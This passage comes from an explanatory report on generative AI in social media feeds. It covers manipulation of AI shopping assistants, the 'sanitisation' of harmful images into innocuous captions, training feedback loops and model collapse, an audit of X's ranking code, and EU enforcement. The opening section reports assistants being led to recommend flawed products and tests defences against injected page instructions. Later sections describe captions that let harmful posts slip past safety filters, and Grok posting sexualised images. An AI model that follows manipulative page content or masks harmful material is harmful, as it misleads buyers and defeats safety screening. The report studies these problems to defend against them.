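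The best of five defences made the model list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking anything. It cut the rate at which Qwen recommended the flawed products from 78% to 39%, but the rate fell only from 80% to 50% for Gemma and from 91% to 73% for Devstral. Telling models to ignore instructions hidden in pages made little difference, since most of the manipulations contained none. Asking for a short reason with each recommendation made Qwen and Devstral recommend the flawed products slightly more often.

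The truthful rewrites barely raised the products' chances, although they followed a template designed for the experiment. A change of style may decide between two otherwise equal products, as in the choices Laurito's team set up, but may not be enough to get a product chosen when it plainly fails the buyer's requirements. This is only suggestive evidence on source preference, because SafeGEO was not designed to compare human with machine writing.

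Real sellers would face obstacles that the experiment removed. The assistant would first have to find their page, and rivals could manipulate their own pages too. Wen and colleagues also tested only text and single requests, so the assistant could not ask the buyer a follow-up question.

SafeGEO studies an assistant on its own. On a platform where the assistant draws on public posts, a seller could use the same techniques in a post and reach buyers in two ways. People might see the post in their feeds, or the assistant might repeat the post's claims to someone who had never seen it. Moving the post down the feed would block only the first route.

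### Sanitisation inside the recommender

A generative model can also mislead a recommender when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Herlihy and colleagues at Pinterest expect a harm they call "sanitization", in which a model describes a harmful post in harmless-sounding terms.

Recommenders often work from a text description of an image, because processing text takes less computation than processing the image again. In one example, researchers gave GPT-4o a photograph of rubbish and used syringes and asked for a caption with a positive tone where possible. The caption included "Join the movement for a cleaner, healthier planet" but did not mention the syringes. Without the instruction about tone, GPT-4o described the scene accurately, including the syringes.

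A company might add such an instruction for good reasons, to keep captions from being gloomy or offensive. But if its safety filter checks only the caption, and the caption describes an appeal for clean streets, the filter will let the picture through. The ranker may then recommend it to people interested in the environment. The same could happen to a post that encourages self-harm if the model describes it as a story of healing.

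Herlihy and colleagues class sanitisation as one kind of "semantic misalignment", a mismatch between the input, the company's instructions and the tendencies the model learned in training. Another is hallucination, where the description includes something that isn't in the post. A third is needless emphasis on a group. GPT-4o described one photograph as showing women "of diverse skin tones and hairstyles", but for a comparable photograph of women from a majority group it mentioned their clothes and the party they were at.

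Their taxonomy also covers harms that begin with a user's search. Some are representational, meaning that the system demeans a group or makes wrong assumptions about who someone is. GPT-4o offered men's items when asked to suggest fashion products for a 25-year-old trader, although the request didn't mention the trader's sex. Others are failures of service. When the researchers told the model not to mention sensitive attributes and asked it to expand a search for "outfits for women 50+", it left out the requested age range and produced general searches such as "classic wardrobe staples for timeless style".

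In the first of these two failures, the model should have ignored its own inferences, and in the second it should have used what the user had told it. Herlihy and colleagues therefore recommend keeping sensitive terms that users choose and filtering out those that the model adds.

To address sanitisation, they advise screening posts before they reach the generative model, letting the model decline a task that doesn't suit the post, and falling back on an older classifier when necessary. A checker should also compare the description with the original post, since a sanitised caption looks acceptable by itself. This comparison gives up some of the savings from working with text alone.

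The researchers illustrate these harms with individual outputs, mostly from GPT-4o. A company could measure how common sanitisation is by taking a random sample of posts that human reviewers judged harmful, running them through its captioning model, and counting how many its safety filter still caught.

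## Training on what the feed selects

Generated posts that appear in a feed can also be used in the next round of training. This can create three feedback loops, and a joint system can have all of them at once.

### Three loops

Suppose a platform begins to show slightly more recipes than gardening tips.

- **The ranker's loop.** People react to the recipes because those are what they see. The ranker trains on these reactions and shows more recipes.
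- **The generator's loop.** The company trains its assistant on posts that got many likes, most of them recipes. People publish what the assistant writes, and the most popular results go into the next training set. This can happen even if the ranker never changes.
- **The joint loop.** The ranker also learns from reactions to the assistant's recipes, so its idea of a promising post changes too. Each system now trains on data that the other has shaped.

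Any feed that retrains on its own data, including LinkedIn's, has the ranker's loop. Each experiment below tests one loop or a single step of one, and none runs the joint loop.

### A language model inside the ranker's loop

The ranker's loop can narrow a feed even without a generative model. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) cites earlier studies in which repeated retraining pushed recommenders towards already popular items. It then examines what happens when a language model supplies some of the training data or makes the recommendations itself.

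From a survey of 116 studies, they identified five jobs that researchers give language models in a recommender:

- inventing extra reactions, for example by guessing which of two unwatched films a user would prefer
- writing profiles of users or items
- choosing or ordering the recommendations
- explaining the recommendations
- running the whole process as an agent

They tested the first three, using one published system for each. GPT-4o generated the synthetic reactions and wrote the profiles, while OPT-6.7B, an older open model, made the recommendations. The data came from public collections of people's activity on MovieLens (films), Amazon (books) and Yelp (businesses).

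The simulation trained each system on the records up to a cutoff date and divided the remaining time into five periods. In each period, the system recommended as many items to each active user as that user had actually consumed during the period. The simulation then added the recommendations to the records as though users had accepted all of them, and retrained the system before the next period. Real users would reject most of the recommendations, so Park and colleagues treat this version as a stress test.

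They first checked the language model's data. On MovieLens, the profiles gave the wrong occupation for 93% of users, the wrong age group for 74% and the wrong gender for 25%. Many errors were likely because someone's job is hard to tell from the films they watch. But GPT-4o also labelled many users as film critics, an occupation that does not appear in the dataset. When the researchers ran it twice on the same information, it gave different ages for 21% of users and different occupations for 15%.

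Next they compared the popularity of the recommended items with that of the items people had actually consumed. Both systems that used generated data favoured popular items more than people did, on all three datasets. The system in which the language model made the recommendations was closer to people's choices in popularity or chose slightly less popular items. However, 4% of the films it recommended, 7% of the books and 13% of the businesses were not in the catalogue, including a restaurant called "BistroChili's". Some of the apparent variety may have come from these invented items.

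Over the five periods, the recommendations became increasingly concentrated on popular items. The other errors persisted but grew little. The error rate for occupations stayed above 93%, and the share of MovieLens users whom GPT-4o labelled male rose only from 85.9% to 86.8%.

To look for system-wide effects, the researchers split users into two groups by their embeddings at the end of the simulation and traced the groups back to the start. With the language-model recommender, the distance between the groups on MovieLens grew from 3.73 to 9.29. LightGCN, a conventional recommender, produced much weaker separation or none. LightGCN's two groups liked different genres, but the language model's groups had almost identical tastes, so taste did not explain their separation.

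The researchers suspected that the language model was relying on its own earlier recommendations. They checked which item in each user's history received the most attention, meaning the most weight in the model's calculations. For 86% to 92% of users, it was an item the system had recommended in an earlier period.

This is weaker evidence of self-reinforcement than it seems. Every item added during the simulation was a recommendation, so a model that simply favoured recent items could give the same result. The researchers also ran a version in which half of the added items were ones that people had really chosen:

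| | All added items were recommendations | Half were people's real choices |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose most-attended item was an earlier recommendation | 86–92% | 45–65% |
| Change in recall on MovieLens, first to last period | Down by up to 6% | Up by 24% |
| Bias and invented information | Present | Present, but generally weaker |

Recall is the share of the items people consumed that the system had recommended. The improvement suggests that a steady supply of real choices can keep a recommender useful even when half of its new data comes from its own output. The improvement also reflects the extra information about users that those choices provided.

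EchoTrace covers a feed alone. Its simulated users cannot refuse a recommendation or tell the model that they aren't film critics.

### Training a model on popular posts

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested one step of the generator's loop by continuing to train language models on posts that had done well on Twitter and measuring the effect on the models' abilities.

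The researchers started with a million public posts from 2021 to 2023. They counted a post as junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens (words or word fragments) and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. For the control group, they chose posts with more than 100 tokens and no reactions. Each set contained roughly 1.2 million tokens, and the researchers used the same training procedure for both. They then briefly trained each model to follow instructions.

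The experiment used four small models, and their performance fell on reasoning and handling long texts. The table shows detailed results for the largest, Llama 3 8B. Higher scores are better in the first two columns and worse in the third.

| Training posts | Science questions, with written reasoning | Finding information in long texts | Risk of following harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
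| No junk | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| All junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Even the control posts made the model somewhat worse, so the fairest comparison is between training on all junk and training on no junk. The science scores differed by 14.9 points and the long-text scores by 18.7. With 20% junk, the scores hardly differed from the control group's. A company that mixed a few popular posts into a much larger body of text might therefore see little or no damage.

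Junk posts were both shorter and more popular than control posts, so Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with each property alone. Choosing posts by popularity lowered the science score by 16.6 points relative to its control, and choosing them by shortness lowered it by 10. Shortness did more harm on the long-text and safety tests, so the abstract's description of popularity as the better indicator of the damage holds only for the science questions.

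The popularity result suggests that filtering out short posts would not be enough in a joint system. A ranker determines which posts many people see, and so influences which posts collect 500 reactions. If a company then selects training data by reactions, the ranking affects the assistant's abilities as well as its style.

The researchers also tried defining junk by its content. GPT-4o-mini marked posts as junk if they had superficial topics or an attention-seeking style, such as clickbait. Its labels agreed with human judgements 76% of the time. Training on these posts lowered the science score from 76.6 to 67.7, but replacing a fifth of them with better posts removed the loss.

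After the model was trained on short, popular posts, 84% of its wrong answers on the science test came from answering without reasoning first. The model may have kept much of its knowledge and picked up a habit of answering briefly, although some of its mistakes were errors of logic or fact.

Attempts at repair only partly worked. The most effective training method used 50,000 instruction-following examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The best repaired models still scored 17.3 points worse than the original on science questions, 9 points worse on long texts and 17.4 points worse on safety. More training on ordinary web text helped less. Without further training, repeated criticism from GPT-4o-mini brought the rate of skipped reasoning back to about the original level, but when the damaged model criticized its own answers, its error rate rose.

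The damage could be easier to repair than this suggests. The researchers deliberately used general-purpose data, whereas a company could train for much longer on problems that require reasoning. The experiment shows that the damage remained after modest repairs in small models, but not that it would be permanent in a commercial assistant.

Most of these posts also date from before or soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when people still wrote nearly all tweets, so the damage did not depend on the posts being machine-written. Training on generated posts adds a separate risk, which grows with their share of the feed.

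### How a small advantage compounds

Suppose 20% of the posts on a platform are generated, and the ranker shows each one 1.5 times as often as a human post. In the next round, people and companies make whatever got views, so the generated share of posts matches its previous share of views. If s is the generated share now, then:

share next round = 1.5s / (1.5s + 1 − s)

In the first round, the 20 generated posts count as 30 and the 80 human posts count as 80, so generated posts get 30/110, or 27%, of the views. The table compares this with two ways of limiting the growth.

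| Round | No limit | Human supply fixed, generated supply limited by views | Generated posts capped at 30% of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 27% | 25% | 27% |
| 3 | 36% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 46% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 56% | 34% | 30% |
| Eventually | Nearly 100% | 37% | 30% |

With no limit, generated posts become the majority by the fifth round, even though the ranker's preference for them never gets stronger. Without that preference, their share would stay at 20%.

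In the next column, people publish 80 posts per round however few views they get. The number of generated posts in each round equals the percentage of views that generated posts got in the round before, and it levels off at about 47. A fixed human supply protects the feed only if something also limits the generated supply, such as cost or the available audience. If makers of generated posts respond to their success by publishing 30 posts, then 45, 68 and 101, the shares are the same as in the first column, and human posts become harder to find even though people publish as many as before.

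The cap is the strictest limit, but it works only on posts that the platform recognises as generated. If the platform recognised 60% of generated posts and capped those at 30% of views, generated posts would still make up 54% of the feed in the fifth round, compared with 56% without a cap. The unrecognised posts would keep their advantage, and their share would continue to grow.

All these figures are invented. The experiments on source preference suggest that a ranker could favour generated posts, but they don't measure how strong that preference would be in a real feed. Makers respond to costs, fashions and moderation as well as views.

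The loop can affect training data sooner than it affects the posts people publish. If a company samples posts in proportion to their views, generated posts make up 27% of its training data in the first round, when they are still 20% of supply. With no limit, they first exceed half of the training data in the fourth round.

### Model collapse

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained indiscriminately on other models' output develop irreversible defects, a process researchers call model collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of this research, the study found that rare events in the original data vanish and the models' behaviour narrows.

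Suppose one human post in 100 is about beekeeping. A model learns this share exactly and generates 100 posts. The chance that none of them is about beekeeping is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If none is, a new model trained only on those posts won't generate any about beekeeping, and neither will later models trained only on its output. After five generations, the chance that beekeeping has disappeared is about 73%. Common subjects usually survive, so the first few generations can look normal.

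A ranker could speed this up. Suppose 1% of posts are about beekeeping, and beekeeping posts always get half as many views as their share of posts would suggest. If the company trains on posts in proportion to views, the subject's share falls to 0.5% and then 0.25%, even if each generation has millions of posts.

The strongest challenge to this prediction comes from *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024), which found that collapse does not occur when generated data accumulates alongside human data instead of replacing it.

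A simplified case shows why. Suppose a model learns only the average length of a post. In the first round it trains on a batch of human posts, and chance gives its estimate an average squared error of 1. In each later round, the latest model generates a new batch of the same size, which adds a fresh chance error of the same size. If the new batch replaces the old one, the errors add up, and the squared error after n rounds is n. If the company keeps every batch, the latest is only 1/n of the training data, so the squared error is:

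1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds there are.

| Round | Generated posts replace the old data | All data kept, including the human posts | A new batch of human posts each round, none generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.60 | 0.05 |

Keeping the old data prevents the error from growing without limit, but the result is still much worse than learning from new human posts. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a similar finding that accumulating too much generated data produces a worse final model than training only on real data.

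Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "collapse". *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that definitions vary, and defines collapse as an error significantly larger than a model would have after training on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, the middle column shows a collapse, since 1.60 is 32 times 0.05. If collapse means an error that grows without limit, the column does not show one.

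The definition also helps explain why papers disagree about how much generated data is safe. *Context Collapse* describes a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in an idealised model when generated data replaces all the real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes this result. These findings can both hold. Suppose 0.1% of posts contain the same mistake. Collecting more posts in the same proportions averages out the random errors but leaves that mistake, so the model stops improving without deteriorating.

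Recent work studies the conditions under which collapse occurs. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists three from earlier research: how good the first model is, how much real data remains, and how the amount of training data changes over time. It also cites a 2026 finding that biased sample selection can speed up collapse. The question was still open in November 2026, when *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cited a new paper on the subject. According to the new paper's title, collapse is avoidable "even as real data vanishes", at least for a simple statistical model.

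The finding on biased selection matters most for a feed. In Gerstgrasser's experiments, each model's output was a random sample, and the researchers left the effect of human filtering to later work. A feed's ranker and users constantly filter posts. This could help by removing the worst generated posts before anyone trains on them, but it could also favour one style so heavily that the others disappear. The experiments with random samples cannot show which effect is stronger.

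There is little evidence either way from commercial models. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on AI and the creative economy, describes the published evidence of collapse in recent releases as "mixed" and notes that platform companies have mostly not disclosed how much generated content they filter out of their training data. According to work cited in *Context Collapse*, some catastrophic predictions assume unrealistic training. A company has good reasons to keep its old data and to drop a new model that performs worse than the last.

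X and Meta are well placed to avoid the worst case because they hold years of posts from before ChatGPT. But a model trained on these posts cannot learn from them about events since then or about how people write now. For that, the companies need recent human posts, which they have to separate from generated ones.

### What X and Meta disclose

According to X's page about Grok, users can choose whether their public posts and their conversations with Grok may be used to train generative models, and making an account private also keeps its posts out of training. The same page says that X may share people's public posts, "top posts" and engagement with xAI to personalise Grok. Personalisation need not involve training, so the page does not show that xAI gives popular posts extra weight when training models.

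X's privacy policy is broader. A copy recorded by the monitoring service ConductAtlas (2026) says that X uses "the information we collect" to train its models, including models that make recommendations and help people write posts. This one permission covers training both the ranker and the generator, which is enough for the joint loop. The policy does not specify which posts or reactions X uses to train each model.

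xAI's own policy was more specific about reactions but less specific about training. The July 2026 version, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Public X posts and engagement data used* (2026), says that the service "uses" public posts along with counts of views, likes, reposts and replies. ConductAtlas' *X posts provided by X to xAI* records that X supplies the posts. A service can use a like count to pick search results without training on it. xAI has since replaced this version of the policy.

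The table compares these terms with Meta's.

| Could train the assistant? | X and xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, for adults |
| Conversations with the assistant | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes; Muse users can turn it off |
| Likes and views | X's wording allows it | Not mentioned |

None of these disclosures gives the figures needed to estimate how strong the loops are. An outsider would have to know how the company samples posts, how much weight it gives popular ones and what share of them is AI-generated.

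European regulators have asked whether X may train on the posts at all. In 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, X's main privacy regulator in the EU, took the company to court over its use of public posts to train Grok. Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts* reports that X suspended the practice and later made its commitment permanent, which ended the case. The FDPIC's *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025) reports that the Swiss data protection commissioner closed a preliminary investigation in March 2025 after establishing that X's users could object to the use of their public posts. X's commitment was therefore probably narrower than Engadget's headline suggests, since users would not need a way to object if X had stopped using the posts altogether.

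On 11 April 2025, the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) announced a formal inquiry into the use of European users' public posts to train Grok. It is examining whether the training was lawful and whether X was open about it. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that the inquiry also covers whether X followed the rule that limits a company to the purposes for which it collected the data. X had answered several rounds of questions by the end of 2025, but the regulator was still gathering information.

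Agents have since given companies access to more than public posts. In November 2026, X confirmed that it had stopped training on information its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people, after a request from the Irish regulator, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relays a Politico report.

On 4 December the Data Protection Commission disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies, which it did not name, had planned to train models on data that agents extracted from private messages. The companies have now promised not to. The regulator considers such training a breach of EU data protection law, partly because the people who wrote the messages may not know that the recipient uses an agent. Several companies have also promised not to train on sensitive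 information such as health data, but talks on this continue.

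## What outsiders could establish about X: the code audit and European law

Researchers usually infer how a feed ranks posts from the posts it shows. This can reveal that the feed favours one party, but not whether the cause is the choice of candidate posts, the ranking weights or a boost for paying accounts. Source code can help distinguish these causes, but researchers seldom get to read it. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one, of news apps, had examined source code. Their own audit of X shows how much outsiders can learn from released code. To learn more, outsiders depend largely on the law, above all the European Union's Digital Services Act.

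### Following a post backwards

Reading all of X's code from beginning to end would take too long, and it would still miss the settings and prompts that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished For You feed and worked back towards the data, a method they call a backwards walk. It has five steps:

1. They listed the components that X and its staff had described as live or recently changed.
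2. They began with the code that assembles the feed and followed its connections to each component.
3. They checked that the feed could still reach the component, and set it aside if not. This is the reachability check.
4. They traced each piece of information the component uses to the program or data that produces it.
5. They rated how much of the component an outsider could inspect, and recorded every point where the trail left the release.

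They used X's own statements only to decide where to look. They based every claim about the code on the code itself, which they searched with the help of Anthropic's Claude and then checked themselves.

One example in the code audit is a reply by someone with a paid blue checkmark, which the system might show to a user who doesn't follow them. About 35 sources can supply posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. The code drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, and services outside the release add facts such as the author's checkmark. A model called Navi, also outside the release, predicts 15 reactions, and the code combines them using weights that X sets elsewhere. The code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the user doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. With these default values, a score of 0.80 would fall to 0.45. An outsider can follow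 these two multiplications but can't find out how the reply got its initial score.

In 2023 X's code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark by four for readers who followed them and by two for everyone else. The 2025 release has no such multipliers, but it still passes the checkmark to Navi, which may have learned to raise or lower scores because of it. To find out, an auditor would have to score the same post with and without the checkmark.

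The reachability check prevented some false alarms. The 2025 release still contains three pipelines from 2023 that the feed no longer uses. Their files refer to 36 settings that are all defined in a July 2023 version of the code but not in the 2025 release, so X could appear to be hiding them. One group of these settings controlled filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. Nothing in the released feed calls those filters any more, but someone who found them by searching the code might have reported that X was suppressing its rivals.

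### What the code reveals and where it stops

Bekavac and Mayer sort components into four classes by how much an outsider can inspect.

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the numbers X uses | The factor that lowers posts by strangers, which is 0.75 unless X overrides it |
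| III. Interface only | That the code asks for a judgement, and what kind it gets back | The component that attaches Grok's labels to posts |
| IV. Opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed |

The components that matter most for filtering and ranking fall into the last two classes. A simple rule, such as the 48-hour limit, is fully visible.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, which are points where code that the feed uses depends on something missing from the release. Some concern the models that score posts and the weights that combine their predictions, and others concern the meaning of Grok's labels. Most of the rest involve lists and data that X keeps elsewhere, such as the evergreen table and the records of which organisations and officials have a special badge.

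Because of these gaps, outsiders cannot answer basic questions, such as what Grok classifies as spam and how many harmless posts the spam filter removes.

Platforms have reasons to keep some of this secret. Spammers could use a full description of the spam rules to avoid them, and rivals could copy a ranking model. Bekavac and Mayer accept that any platform will withhold some details for these reasons, but point out that outsiders can't judge whether a particular omission is justified.

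### Grok's 13 annotations

Of the 13 annotations that Grok can attach to a post, seven concern safety and quality: flags for spam, violence, gore, adult content and low quality, a score for "slop", and a record of Grok's full set of judgements. The other six describe the content: its main category (in two formats), its tags, text in images, a "sunny" score and its political inclination.

The values of the political inclination label include left, right and neutral. A comment in the code says that the label is for measurement only and does not affect recommendations. The audit supports this for the released code, where no filter, scoring rule or model input uses the label.

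X's released code can count the left, right and neutral posts it serves a reader and record the totals with that reader's user ID. This logging is off by default. If it were on, and the log showed 40 posts labelled left and 3 labelled right, anyone with access could make a good guess at the reader's politics. Bekavac and Mayer consider inferring the politics of identifiable authors close to processing political opinions, a sensitive category under EU data protection law. They found no evidence that X uses the counts for advertising or to train other models, but the released code isn't enough to rule this out.

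X could also have a good reason to count posts by their politics, since a company that wants to know whether its feed favours one side needs some measure of each post's politics. The measure is only useful if the labels are accurate. Suppose a feed contains 50 left-wing and 50 right-wing posts, and Grok recognises 90% of the left-wing ones but only 60% of the right-wing ones, and labels the rest neutral. The log would contain 45 left-wing and 30 right-wing posts, so a balanced feed would seem to lean left.

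Publishing the prompts would help outsiders look for errors like this, but it wouldn't let them reproduce every decision. Grok labels a post once, and the system stores and reuses that label. If an auditor runs the same model on the same post, it may produce a different label. An auditor who wants to know why a post disappeared therefore also needs the stored label.

### What the August 2026 release changed

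The audit covers the code that X released in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer began their analysis before X opened its new repository in January 2026, and X's help pages still referred to the old one. They did not examine the new code, so the comparison below is approximate.

| Dead ends in the 2025 release | After the August 2026 release |
|---|---|
| The weights of predicted reactions | Closed: X published them |
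| The two ranking models, Navi and Phoenix | Partly closed: the code for training and running the current ranker is public, but the live model's trained parameters are not |
| The program that produces Grok's labels | Partly closed: the labelling programs are public, but their prompts are not |
| The definitions of the labels, including the political ones | Open: without the prompts, the names are the main evidence |
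| The switches that turn components on and off | Partly closed: some settings are public, but the last switch for reply-bait labels is not |
| Interest-similarity scores, reputation data, topic codes, the evergreen table and video index, three kinds of badge, and the video carousel | Not established: someone would have to trace them through the new code |

The published weights show which reactions X rewards, one of the audit's main questions. An outsider can use them to calculate how much a 10% chance of a like adds to a post's score. But without the live model's trained parameters, an outsider can't check whether Cara really has a 10% chance of liking Ana's comet photograph.

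For the labels, Bekavac and Mayer ask for Grok's prompts, its training objectives and its accuracy on each label. They also want X to mark which parts of the code are in use and to update the public version whenever it changes the live one. X now updates its public code more often. The old repository received only two substantive updates after its release in March 2023, while X has revised the new one repeatedly since August.

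None of this proves that X runs the published code. In July, Musk promised to let outsiders check, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. Outsiders would need access to X's live systems to settle the matter, because even a fully inspectable formula is evidence only about the published code.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act has special rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These include services of Meta, X, LinkedIn and TikTok (Peers, 2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules. Six of the Act's articles are particularly relevant to a joint system.

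| Article | What the company must do | What this could reveal about a joint system |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain in plain language the main parameters of its recommender and how users can change them | Whether chats with the assistant help decide what people see |
| 34 | Assess the systemic risks of its service every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them | Whether the company considered the assistant and the feed together |
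| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | What it changed as a result |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Whether an outsider tested any of this |
| 38 | Offer at least one recommender option that is not based on profiling | What the feed looks like without a personal profile |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers | Settings, stored labels and logs |

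Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. The Act lists recommender design as a factor in these risks, so a company can't limit its assessment to what users post.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act could help regulators and researchers get past some of the audit's dead ends. It lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender works, and it lets approved researchers request non-public data they need to study systemic risks. The Act neither mentions nor excludes source code in this context. Bekavac and Mayer suggest using their list of dead ends to make such requests specific. For example, a researcher could ask X for the political label's definition, its error rates and a sample of stored annotations, rather than asking whether Grok is biased.

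The European Commission's case against TikTok shows how Articles 34 and 35 apply to a feed alone. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, describes "rabbit holes" in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image to people who interact with them. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed this risk or done enough to reduce it. Each video might be harmless by itself, so a company that checks posts one at a time could miss the problem.

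Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, sees implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. Those implications could extend to a feed that learns from conversations. If someone tells an assistant that they are lonely and the ranker uses this, a sequence of sad videos could start before the person has watched one. However, the finding against TikTok is not final, and the Commission's announcement does not mention assistants.

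### Why the first audits were hard to compare

Yearly audits under Article 37 could in principle show outsiders whether platforms follow these rules. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared the first round of recommender audits for Facebook, YouTube, Pinterest, Snap, TikTok and X. It found that the auditors had used different definitions and tests, so two platforms could both pass without meeting the same standard.

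The Act doesn't define some of its main terms, and several companies supplied their own definitions. For example, it requires that the choice between recommender options be "directly and easily accessible". Snap defined "easily accessible" as available to all users. Pinterest's definition required a pop-up when people first made the choice and a short route through the settings after that. A control five menus deep could satisfy Snap's definition but not Pinterest's.

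The companies also disagreed about what counts as a "main parameter". TikTok defined them as "broad categories of signals", and Snap defined them as the primary factors that determine its recommendations. X and Google gave their auditors no definition. In a joint system, a company using a broad definition might tell users that "your activity" shapes their feed without mentioning that this includes private conversations with an assistant.

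The tests varied just as much:

| Platform | How the auditor examined the recommender |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings |
| Pinterest | Read documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling had an effect |
| Facebook | Reviewed documents and one sample change to a recommender |
| X | Reviewed public and internal documents, with fewer tests than planned |

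Chapman considers YouTube's approach the strongest because the auditor checked what the system did. A setting that turns off personalisation can look correct in the documentation and still leave the feed unchanged. An auditor can find this out by comparing the results, but perhaps not by reading a policy.

X's auditor cut back its testing because experts it needed were not available. The summary of methods in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, another edition of Chapman's analysis, also includes the audit's explanation that X's parameters are hard to rank because the importance of each may change, given the kind of models X uses. This is a fair point, since a trained model can rely on the author for one post and the topic for another. But it doesn't justify withholding the weights, which are fixed numbers until X changes them.

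Chapman acknowledges that some inconsistency was to be expected in the first round of audits because the Commission had given auditors little guidance. He recommends common definitions and a minimum standard of evidence. The reports rarely explained which platform data the auditors had used, and it was unclear whether they had looked at weights or at surveys of users. These audits came before X announced its switch to a Grok-based recommender, so they can't show how well an auditor would handle the joint system.

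### The fine and the Grok investigation

The Commission has pursued X over both its older features and Grok.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | The Commission opens proceedings against X |
| 5 December 2025 | It fines X €120 million for three breaches |
| 26 January 2026 | It opens an investigation of Grok and extends the one on X's recommenders |
| 15 July 2026 | It accepts X's plan to correct the breaches behind the fine |
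| 24 September 2026 | The US government announces its application to support X's court challenge |

The fine, the first under the Act, was for three breaches, none of which concerned ranking or Grok. The first was the blue checkmark, which looked like proof of identity although anyone could buy it. The second was X's public archive of advertisements, which lacked clear information about what the ads contained and who paid for them. The third was X's failure to give researchers effective access to public data, as eucrim reports. That breach matters most for a joint system, because researchers need the platform's data to measure how widely an assistant's posts spread.

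X and Musk have each asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The EU has also accepted corrective measures that X proposed for the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). This did not end the court case.

The US government's arguments in support of X concern who can be liable. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) accuses the Commission of exceeding its jurisdiction and of looking past the company to Musk personally and his unrelated businesses. A spokesperson replied that the Commission was enforcing the law objectively and had a solid case, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026).

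The dispute over liability could affect the size of later fines, which the Act limits to 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. Suppose, with invented figures, that X earned €3 billion a year and all of its owner's companies together earned €100 billion. The limit would be €180 million if only X's turnover counted and €6 billion if the turnover of all the companies did. The dispute could also matter for a joint system in which one company runs the feed, another makes the assistant and the same person controls both.

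The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 after Grok posted sexualised images in replies on X. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental health. It will also examine whether X sent it a special risk report before launching Grok features with a critical impact on those risks. The Commission said that the risks "seem to have materialised", but opening an investigation does not establish that X broke the law.

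On the same day, the Commission extended its 2023 proceedings to cover all the systemic risks of X's recommenders. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) notes that this includes the effect of X's announced switch to a Grok-based recommender. X's current ranker uses only Grok's architecture, so X could reasonably say that the ranker does not share the chatbot's tendency to produce offensive text. X would still have to assess what the ranker promotes and how Grok's labels affect it.

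This division puts Grok's output mainly in one investigation and the ranking in the other, so the Commission could miss an effect that depends on both. For example, if the ranker showed women's photographs to the people most likely to ask Grok to undress them, the Commission would have to combine evidence from the two cases to detect this.

According to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), the Grok investigation was still open in early December 2026. No decision on the Grok-based recommender appears to be public.

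### Whether the assistant counts as part of the platform

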